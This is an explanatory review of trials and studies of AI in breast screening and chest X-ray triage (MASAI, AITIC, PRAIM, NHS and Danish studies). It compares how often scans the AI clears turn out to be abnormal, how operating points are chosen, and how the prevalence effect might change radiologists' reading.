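The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
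|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data on interval cancers are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which the researchers had set out to rule out.

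The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had mainly caught tumours that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the two numbers would be closer. Many of the extra cancers may have been ones that would have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. It is fairly reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

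### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader a risk score and, on the more suspicious scans, marks to check. This combination did better than two readers without AI, but because the trial made both changes together, it did not isolate the value of the second reader. A single reader without AI might have done worse, and two readers with AI might have done better.

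MASAI also did not test autonomous clearance, because a radiologist read every scan, including those with a score of 1. (The AITIC trial did leave low-scoring scans unread.) MASAI's radiologists had cancers to find in the lower-scoring scans. In earlier retrospective studies of the same AI version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so about one in ten had a lower score. A service that let AI clear scans alone would probably set its cut-off well below 9 and miss fewer of these cancers. MASAI's headline results cannot show how many it would miss, because they include any cancers the human readers caught.

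At the other end of the scale, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom AI had placed in its highest-risk group. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say, and it's hard to disagree. If the radiologists had been less selective, the AI's flags could have led to considerably more recalls.

Fourteen of those 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and all the reading took place at one unit in Malmö. The increase in cancer detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' growing familiarity with AI and trust in it could explain the difference.

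The design also makes MASAI a poor test of whether readers lose skill. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group, so they kept reading without AI in about half of their sessions for the full 20 months. This would have reduced any effect of AI on their unaided skill over time.

Guideline writers have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest giving both readers AI support and advise against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. New Italian guidelines accept MASAI's approach of using AI to choose between one reader and two, but advise against replacing the second reader with AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence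 revolutionises mammography screening*. The two uses differ less than they seem to, since a scan sent to single reading loses its second reader either way. Schiaffino and colleagues think AI could at least partly replace one reader if programmes monitor the results closely.

A 44% cut in screen reading would save a much smaller share of radiologists' total working time. Radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend about 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers would free about 4.5%. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the extra assessments would take more time than that.

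### What else a second reader is for

A radiologist who reads alone and misses a visible cancer may not find out until the woman develops symptoms or has her next screening. With two readers, a colleague's disagreement can prompt another look at the scan while there is still time to act, and the first reader can learn from the mistake.

That learning doesn't happen automatically. Peter Lauritzen, a Norwegian radiologist who studied 1,071 double-read abdominal CT scans, argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* that errors will persist unless radiologists discuss their discrepancies systematically, which Norwegian hospitals were not doing. Discussion may also help where only one radiologist reads each scan. Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee suggest in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* that regular informal meetings may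 make screening more accurate in the United States, where patients would probably benefit from more than one reader.

New readers need the second reader most. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reading list, which held about 93% of the scans in the AI group. This rule affected one of the 16 radiologists. If a service adopted it for all screening, its newest readers would read only the riskiest 7% of scans and would see many cancers but very few ordinary normal breasts, unless the service set aside other scans for them to practise on.

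Double reading also lets a service compare its readers. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight Dutch radiologists across more than 212,000 readings. A service can calculate recall and detection rates with single reading too, but those rates don't show which cancers one reader missed and a colleague would have caught.

AI can take over some of this. It assesses every scan, never skips a difficult one out of tiredness, and could show radiologists which recalled cancers they had overlooked. Consensus meetings were as common in MASAI's AI group as in the control group, so radiologists there could still discuss hard cases with colleagues. But AI can't provide a check on itself. The researchers in Germany learned of the AI's 13 missed cancers because radiologists had read the same scans. One was a triple-negative tumour in a 65-year-old woman, which one of the two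 radiologists saw even though the AI had given her mammogram a score of 2 out of 10.

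## How many abnormal scans does AI clear by mistake?

In a Spanish breast screening trial, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 1,800 of the mammograms that AI cleared. At five NHS hospital sites, about 1 in 400 of the chest X-rays that AI classified as normal had a clinically important finding. Both figures leave out abnormalities that the radiologists also missed, so the real rates are probably higher. Still, the AI strategy in the Spanish trial found more cancers overall than having two radiologists read every scan, because AI also helped radiologists with the scans it didn't clear.

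### Eleven cancers in Córdoba

The most direct evidence on clearing mammograms comes from AITIC, a trial in the screening unit at Córdoba. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, describes the trial, which included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Ordinary digital mammograms were used for 17,333 of the women and tomosynthesis for the other 13,968. In tomosynthesis, a computer combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast.

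Each woman's scan was assessed under two strategies in parallel. In the standard one, two radiologists read it without AI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that in the other strategy, Transpara first scored the scan from 1 to 10, as in MASAI. Under this strategy, scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 or more.

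| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the 5% increase the researchers had set as their limit. That is about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers.

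AI cleared 19,917 scans, and 11 of them showed a cancer that standard reading had caught. The miss rate among cleared scans was 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. Those 11 cancers were about 1 in 18 of the 198 that standard reading found.

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers than standard reading, but it missed 24 that standard reading found. Of the 252 cancers found in total, both strategies found 174 and only the AI strategy found 54. AI had cleared 11 of the 24 missed cancers. The other 13 had scores of 8 or more, so two radiologists read them with AI support and still missed them.

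All 54 extra cancers must have been found through AI-supported reading of the 11,384 scans that were not cleared, because nobody read the cleared ones. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. This comparison leaves out the other 13 misses and makes clearance look responsible for a gain that came from AI-supported reading. A programme could keep the AI support and still have one radiologist read the low-scoring scans, as MASAI did.

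That extra reading would find few cancers. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 10 of the 11 cancers in the cleared scans had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. One radiologist reading all 19,917 cleared scans might therefore have found about 6 of the 11, or one cancer for every 3,300 scans. A second reader in ordinary double reading finds one for every 1,300 to 2,700 scans. A service short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, accepting that it would miss those six or so cancers.

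The extra cancers the AI strategy found may also matter less, on average, than those it missed. It found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers, and a larger share of its invasive cancers were small, low-grade and confined to the breast. As in MASAI, some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so subtracting 24 from 54 may overstate the benefit.

Nine of the 11 cancers that AI cleared were in tomosynthesis scans. Judging by the workload saved on each type of scan, AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so it missed a cancer in roughly 1 in 1,000 of the tomosynthesis scans it cleared and 1 in 5,400 of the mammograms. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 in ordinary mammograms, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers, and barely changed in tomosynthesis. Eleven cancers are too few to measure the difference in misses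 precisely, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis still shouldn't count on AITIC's overall gain. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot's team wants more research on AI in tomosynthesis.

Transpara's European certificate does not cover clearance, and ScreenPoint describes this use as investigational.

### What PRAIM's "normal" label missed

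PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites in support of its certificate, was almost 15 times as large as AITIC. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan, regardless of the AI's result.

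Vara's software labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, with a cut-off meant to cover about 60% of all scans. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep the decision. Radiologists changed their decision 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

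After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7. The adjustment had to correct for a large imbalance between the groups. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use Vara's viewer, and some used it for the scans labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks on their correction, but AITIC avoids the problem because it applied both strategies to every woman.

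PRAIM better shows what the scans cleared by AI would contain. AI labelled 262,055 scans normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of those women, or 1 in 5,800. These were 1.6% of all the cancers found. In a separate simulation summarised by Vara (2026), the company's researchers set the cut-off to keep 98% of the cancers that radiologists find at screening. With that setting, one would expect AI to label about 2% of those cancers normal, which is close to the PRAIM result.

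The true number may be higher than 45 if the label itself made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found cancer in 1 in 4,300 normal-labelled scans when neither reader used Vara's viewer, but 1 in 7,700 when at least one did. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no label. The choice of viewer could explain some of the gap in detection. If the label explains the gap, the rate without the viewer is the better estimate of how often clearance would miss cancer.

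Clearance would also have prevented many unnecessary recalls. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and found one cancer for every 68 recalls, compared with one for every 7 across the whole study. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

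This calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining scans just as they did. It also keeps two readers on those scans, but the mode that Vara (2026) had certified requires only "at least one radiologist". PRAIM did not test or calculate the effect of clearing the low-scoring scans and giving the rest to one reader. PRAIM's researchers have also not yet reported interval cancers.

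### Thirty-one misses in the NHS

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which AI assessed each X-ray without affecting the patient's care. The trial covered 63,083 chest X-rays of adults at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The commercial software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classified 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%, meaning that it classified about 3% of abnormal X-rays as normal. Its specificity was 35%, so radiologists would still have had to read about two-thirds of the normal X-rays.

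Experts reviewed the cases where AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give this as a rate of 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But most of those X-rays could not have been wrongly cleared, because the AI had called them abnormal. Among the 12,422 it called normal, the rate is 0.25%. The 0.25% rate applies to a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared. The 0.05% rate can also mislead a service that is comparing products, because an AI that clears very few scans will have a low rate even if it is often wrong about them.

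The trial's negative predictive value was 94%, so about 750 of the 12,422 X-rays the AI cleared had reports that counted as abnormal. A language-processing program had sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and experts found that it had sorted 412 of them wrongly. Without those, about 340 disagreements between the AI and the radiologists remain, of which 31 mattered. The miss rate for one AI on one set of X-rays could therefore be 6%, 2.7%, 0.25% or 0.05%, depending on what counts as a miss and which total the misses are divided by.

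Storey and colleagues suggest that nearly a fifth of chest X-rays could have lower priority in the reporting queue. This is more cautious than clearance because a radiologist would still read them.

### Radiologists miss things too

An earlier Danish study compared AI with chest radiologists on X-rays from 1,529 patients. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), AI correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), or 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also classified 10 abnormal X-rays as normal. Nine of these had trivial findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, whose subtle pneumonia showed on a CT scan five hours later. The radiologist had also reported his X-ray as normal.

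In their 2024 study of operating points, Plesner and colleagues also checked the hospitals' own radiology reports. The reports had classed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether AI or a human had made them. A miss was critical if it would have required a phone call to the referring doctor, a check of the patient's file or a recommendation for follow-up imaging.

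When the researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity as the reports, its misses were more serious on average. Plesner, quoted by RSNA, attributes this to radiologists interpreting findings in light of the patient's situation, which AI does not do. A radiologist may leave out an old scar that everyone knows about, which counts as a miss but harms nobody. The AI needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to bring critical misses down to the reports' level of about 1%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. So an AI that only matched radiologists' sensitivity would be less safe than they are. At the stricter settings meant for clearance, with sensitivity of 98.0% and above, the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports.

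The broadest summary of chest X-ray studies is less helpful than its size suggests. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Yuriy Vasilev and colleagues in Moscow pooled 11 studies and estimated a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, because five of the studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied enormously. AI cleared anything from 15.0% to 99.8% of the X-rays. (One of the listed shares is wrong: the 28% for the 2023 Danish study is the share of normal X-rays.)

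The assessment does not compare how often cleared scans were abnormal, but its counts can be used to calculate this. The rate ranges from 0.08% at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates to 27% for an early British system that sorted hospital X-rays by urgency. In an Indian study of a million X-rays, the rate was only 0.1% even though the AI missed a third of the abnormal scans, because only 3 in 1,000 X-rays were abnormal.

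Vasilev and colleagues rely most on their own study of 575,549 preventive chest X-rays in Moscow, in which AI cleared 54.8% of the X-rays and missed 290 abnormalities. The assessment lists no false positives for this study, which would mean that 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray. The same article puts the usual figure at 1% to 20%. Every X-ray that the AI did not clear appears to have been counted as abnormal. If so, the pooled specificity is too high, but the miss rate is unaffected.

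| Study | Scans AI called normal | Misses counted | Share of all scans | Among scans called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC (mammograms) | 19,917 | 11 cancers | 0.04% | 1 in 1,800 |
| PRAIM (mammograms) | 262,055 | 45 cancers | 0.01% | 1 in 5,800 |
| Storey and colleagues (chest) | 12,422 | 31 clinically significant | 0.05% | 1 in 400 |
| Vasilev and colleagues, Moscow (chest) | 315,491 | 290 abnormal | 0.05% | 1 in 1,100 |
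| Danish hospitals, 2023 (chest) | 130 | 1 critical | 0.07% | 1 in 130 |

### Why these rates are hard to compare

There is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and the choice of definition can change a miss rate tenfold. In the 2023 Danish study, if "normal" means a perfect chest, the nine X-rays with trivial findings count as AI errors, and the miss rate among the X-rays the AI called normal is 1 in 13. If it means a chest with nothing to act on, those nine count as correct and the rate falls to 1 in 130. Nash and colleagues add the example of patients who have had an operation, in whom a change could be an expected result of surgery or an emergency. They want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition, and manufacturers to publish the one they used.

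Some products don't score how normal a scan is. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Dutch researchers used software that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. They had to create their own "normality" score by subtracting the highest of the ten from 100. Rib fractures are not among the ten, so an X-ray with a broken rib and nothing else wrong could score as very normal.

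Mammography has a clearer standard because a biopsy can confirm a cancer, but someone has to suspect the cancer first. If AI and the radiologists all miss a tumour, a study that relies on the radiologists' findings counts this as agreement. AITIC could not use interval cancers to compare its two strategies, because each woman was screened under both. The NHS trial could also overlook tumours that everyone missed, because its experts reviewed only disagreements.

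Older studies with longer follow-up give an idea of how many missed cancers this leaves out. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven of them, including an earlier one from Córdoba with 15,987 scans and the same cut-off as AITIC. The AI in that study gave low scores to 13 cancers, all interval cancers on scans that radiologists had also cleared. That is about 1 in 880 of the scans the AI would have cleared, but a count of only the cancers found at screening would have shown no misses. In a Danish study of 114,421 women, with a stricter cut-off, the equivalent figure was 1 in 680.

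On these numbers, cleared mammograms may contain two or three times as many cancers as the 11 reported in AITIC. Some of those cancers were not visible at the time, and standard reading would also have missed the others. They therefore don't show that clearance makes screening worse, but they are still a concern for a woman whose scan was cleared.

Measuring rare misses also takes very large studies. If a study finds no misses in *n* cleared scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an NHS evaluation, included 458 normal X-rays. Even if the AI had cleared all of them and made no mistakes, the true miss rate could have been as high as 1 in 150. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cleared scans with no misses. The same limits apply to a hospital auditing its own cleared scans.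 AITIC's 11 cancers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,600.

### Which lesions, and whose?

Most of the 11 cancers that AI cleared in AITIC were subtle. In a Norwegian study of 122,969 mammograms that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, the cancers that AI missed by scoring them low also tended to be smaller than those it detected. But 88% of the missed cancers were invasive, compared with 84% of the detected ones.

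Not every cancer that AI misses is small or subtle. In a Swedish study that used an older version of Transpara, the AI gave low scores to seven cancers. Three were small, slow-growing tubular cancers, but three others measured 20 mm. Six of the seven were in women with dense breasts and appeared as spiculated masses, whose radiating spikes are a classic sign of breast cancer. Dense tissue can hide this sign, but radiologists had found all seven cancers.

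Most of the chest X-ray misses in the NHS trial involved subtle or overlapping lesions. The Danish examples include a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which both the radiologist and the AI missed, the AI at every setting. In a 64-year-old man, the tip of a central line, a tube placed in a large vein, may have gone into the wrong vein. The AI flagged that X-ray at its two stricter settings but not at the 98.0% setting.

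Comparing scans with older images could prevent some of these errors, because a shadow that was not there last year is easier to recognize as a possible problem. The AI systems in the 2023 Danish study and the Dutch study did not process earlier X-rays.

AI misses a larger share of abnormal scans in hospital patients than in people who come for a routine check. In the Moscow assessment, its sensitivity averaged 96.2% in hospital studies and 99.9% in studies of the general population. Nash and colleagues also cite studies in which AI was less sensitive for patients from minority ethnic groups. The average miss rate could be low even if the rate in such a group were much higher, and with only 11 or 31 misses in total, researchers have too few cases to tell whether it is.

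### Choosing how many cancers to miss

Choosing an operating point means deciding how many missed cancers to accept for a given saving in reading. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) set out a way to make that decision explicit in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They define three miss rates, each a share of the *F* scans that AI clears.

- The gross rate counts every cancer in the cleared scans. If radiologists would have caught *a* of these and missed *b*, it is (*a* + *b*)/*F*.
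- The net rate, *a*/*F*, leaves out the cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway.
- The adjusted net rate allows for radiologists doing better on the remaining scans. If they used to miss *c* cancers there and now catch a share *q* of them, the rate is (*a* − *qc*)/*F*.

AITIC's 11 cancers are net misses, and the 13 in the earlier Córdoba study are gross misses with a net of zero.

Bernstein and colleagues showed how the rates behave by applying Mirai, an open-source AI model, to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre. Within a year of screening, 864 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers compared two cut-offs on Mirai's risk score and assumed for illustration that *q* was 30%.

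| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught (net) | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |
| Adjusted net misses, if *q* is 30% | −9 | 121 |

The 0.20 cut-off comes from Youden's J, a standard statistical rule that picks the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. It is a poor rule for clearance because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity, and here it would clear a quarter of all the cancers. The 0.05 cut-off is based on how many scans AI can clear before the total number of missed cancers rises.

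As AI clears more scans, the number of cancers missed per reading saved rises quickly. At the lower cut-off, AI saves about 1,400 readings for each net missed cancer. Raising the cut-off to the higher level saves another 44,093 readings but adds 111 net missed cancers, or about one for every 400 readings. Bernstein and colleagues leave it to each service to decide what is acceptable. They avoid the usual economic method, which puts a value on each outcome, because they think such values are hard to define and justify.

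The counts don't carry over to European programmes, because Mirai was less accurate in this exercise than Transpara or Vara's software appears to be in screening, and the data came from a single centre with only a year of follow-up. The method does carry over, and it shows how much the balance between cancers lost and gained depends on *q*. At the 0.05 cut-off, radiologists would need to catch 23% of the cancers they used to miss in the remaining scans to make up for the 30 that AI cleared. At 0.20, they could not make up the loss even by catching all 66 they used to miss. With this model, once AI clears more than about 60% of scans, better reading of the rest cannot make up for the cancers it clears.

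Nobody has measured *q* for clearance on its own. In AITIC, radiologists did much better on the remaining scans, but they had AI support while reading them, and Bernstein's model doesn't include that support. The model also considers only values of *q* from 10% to 70%, which assumes that radiologists improve. If clearing routine scans made them worse at hard ones, they would make more errors on the scans that contain nearly all the cancers. At the 0.05 cut-off, radiologists had caught 686 cancers in the scans that AI left to them. Catching 5% fewer would mean missing 34 more cancers, compared with the 30 lost through clearance itself.

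## Do radiologists read differently once the normal scans are gone?

People searching images for something miss it more often when it is rare. Radiologists whose worklist has lost many of its normal scans should therefore catch more of the remaining cancers and raise more false alarms. They would be readier to call a scan abnormal, without necessarily being better or worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. The size of the change is much less certain than its direction, because most experiments altered the mix of scans far more than autonomous clearance does.

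### Fifty cancers slipped into a Boston clinic

Psychologists call this tendency the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described it in *Nature* in 2005, after asking ordinary volunteers to look for tools in cluttered, overlapping images similar to baggage X-rays. The volunteers saw about 2,000 images when 2% contained a tool, and a few hundred when half did, according to Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). They missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, and raised fewer false alarms. In later experiments, making targets rarer was enough to raise miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many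 of their misses are quick responses they can correct if given the chance.

Radiologists can't read thousands of images in an afternoon. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe therefore slipped test cases into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours.

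The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of 12% in the later session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The obvious weakness of this experiment is that the setting changed along with the mix of scans. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists are unlikely to try harder for a test than for patients they believe are real. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) offers some support, since its radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory on the same mammograms. If the setting mattered in Boston too, it should have worked against the result Evans and colleagues got.

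### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory separates how well a reader can tell abnormal scans from normal ones from how willing the reader is to call a scan abnormal. Suppose that every scan gives a reader some impression of how suspicious it looks, measured on a single scale. Normal scans average 0 on this scale and abnormal scans average higher, but both vary, so some normal scans look worse than some abnormal ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime") and measures ability. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reader calls a scan abnormal, and it measures willingness. (Psychologists also call *d*′ "sensitivity", but here that word keeps its medical meaning.)

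A hypothetical reader with a *d*′ of 2.5 and a strict criterion of 1.88 raises a false alarm on 3% of normal scans and catches 73% of abnormal ones. If the reader lowers the criterion to 1.28, false alarms rise to 10% and detection to 89%. The reader's skill is the same in both cases, so returning to the stricter criterion would lose the extra detections.

Most of the prevalence effect seems to be a change in criterion. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people used a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Small studies tended to report the largest shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high. The researchers could also get usable data for fewer than half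 of the eligible comparisons.

The Boston results do not fit a change of criterion alone. The radiologists' hit and false alarm rates imply a *d*′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the later session. If only the criterion had moved, misses would have fallen from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. With so few cases, the rest of the drop could be chance, or it could reflect more thorough searching. In the leading account of the prevalence effect, people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search, and they give up sooner when targets are rare. A radiologist who searches for longer may find a cancer that a quicker reader never looked at directly.

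### When expectations made little difference

Several experiments on radiologists found much weaker effects. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, showed 13 trainee radiologists ten short videos moving through the inside of a colon, five of them with a polyp. The trainees saw the same videos three times, believing that they came from groups in which 20%, 50% or 80% of patients had an abnormality. They found the polyp in 71%, 86% and 75% of viewings respectively. The drop at 20% fits the prevalence effect, but the drop at 80% does not. Two difficult videos probably account for most of the variation.

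Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays but varied how many they expected to be abnormal. Those who expected more abnormalities looked longer and at more places, but were no more accurate. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, varied what 33 radiologists were told about the patients. The radiologists raised more false alarms when they thought the patients had previously had cancer than when they thought the patients were applying for visas, but did not find significantly more nodules.

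These three experiments changed what the radiologists expected but not the images. After clearance, a radiologist would read a different mix of scans for months, which might influence them more than a sentence read out before a test. But an older laboratory study by Gur and others varied the real share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% and found no effect on accuracy. When the researchers reanalysed the data in 2008, they did find changes in confidence that would fit a shift in criterion.

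Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for abnormal blood cells, both experts and novices adjusted their criterion to the mix only when they got feedback. Radiologists in screening learn the outcome for women they recall, but may wait years to hear about a cancer they missed. They could therefore adjust to a new mix more slowly, and by less, than people in laboratory studies.

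### When half the mammograms show cancer

A Swedish reader study used a very enriched set of old screening mammograms from 758 women at Karolinska University Hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the double reading and held consensus discussions, without being told how many of the women had cancer. At least six weeks later, they repeated the process with an AI system's scores and marks on the screen. The researchers compared both rounds with the decisions made in the original screening.

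| | Cancers caught, of 379 | Sensitivity | Healthy women recalled, of 379 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 61% | 6 | 98% |
| Enriched list, no AI | 307 | 81% | 124 | 67% |
| Enriched list, with AI | 284 | 75% | 53 | 86% |

(The study's abstract gives the original specificity as 323 of 379, which would be 85%. The results section has 373, which matches the stated 98%.)

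The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and unconsciously lowered their criterion. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The original screening figures imply a *d*′ of about 2.4, whereas these radiologists' *d*′ on the enriched list was only about 1.3. A reader with a *d*′ of 2.4 could catch 81% of the cancers while recalling about 23 healthy women, but these radiologists recalled 124.

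The readers in the experiment were different people from the original readers and had less to go on. The original readers could see earlier mammograms, biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported. The *d*′ figures are rough, since they assume bell-curve distributions and some of the cancers may not have been visible. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat 67% as a forecast of specificity after clearance.

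With AI output on the screen, the radiologists moved back towards ordinary screening standards. The AI's threshold matched the specificity of an average radiologist reading an ordinary list. The output helped them separate the two groups better (*d*′ rose to about 1.8), but they caught 23 fewer cancers because they also became stricter about which scans they flagged. A service that clears normal scans and gives its readers AI output on the rest may therefore cancel part of the prevalence effect, depending on the AI's threshold.

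### How far does clearance change the mix?

In screening, most of the scans left for radiologists after AI clearance have no detected cancer. In AITIC, the Spanish breast screening trial, AI removed nearly two-thirds of the scans. The AI strategy found cancer in 7 of every 1,000 women, and all of these cancers were in the scans that radiologists still read, a rate of 20 per 1,000. About 98 of every 100 scans they read therefore had no detected cancer.

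Chest X-ray lists start with a different share of abnormal scans. In the NHS trial by Storey and colleagues, that share would have risen from about 47% to 57%. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a Korean study of health checks, falls in between. The last column of the table shows how much the odds change, where the odds are the number of abnormal scans for each normal one.

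| | Abnormal before | Abnormal after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC, mammograms | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8 |
| Yoo and colleagues, health-check chest X-rays | 6.9% | 11.1% | 1.7 |
| Storey and colleagues, hospital chest X-rays | 47% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Evans and colleagues' experiment | about 1% | 50% | about 100 |

Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their criterion more when the gap in prevalence was wider, and that the relationship was roughly linear. If it also holds for small gaps, AITIC's change of just over one percentage point should barely affect readers. But they only tested gaps between 25 and 48 points, so the relationship is untested at the small gaps relevant to screening.

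In theory, a reader should lower the criterion when the odds of cancer rise, to keep the best balance between misses and false alarms. The optimal reduction is the logarithm of the change in odds, divided by *d*′. For AITIC and a reader with a *d*′ of 2.5, that is 0.41. Starting from the strict criterion in the earlier example, detection would rise from 73% to 85% and false alarms from 3% to 7%. The change would be noticeable even though 98% of the list is still normal, with about two more cancers detected and 40 more false alarms per 1,000 scans read.

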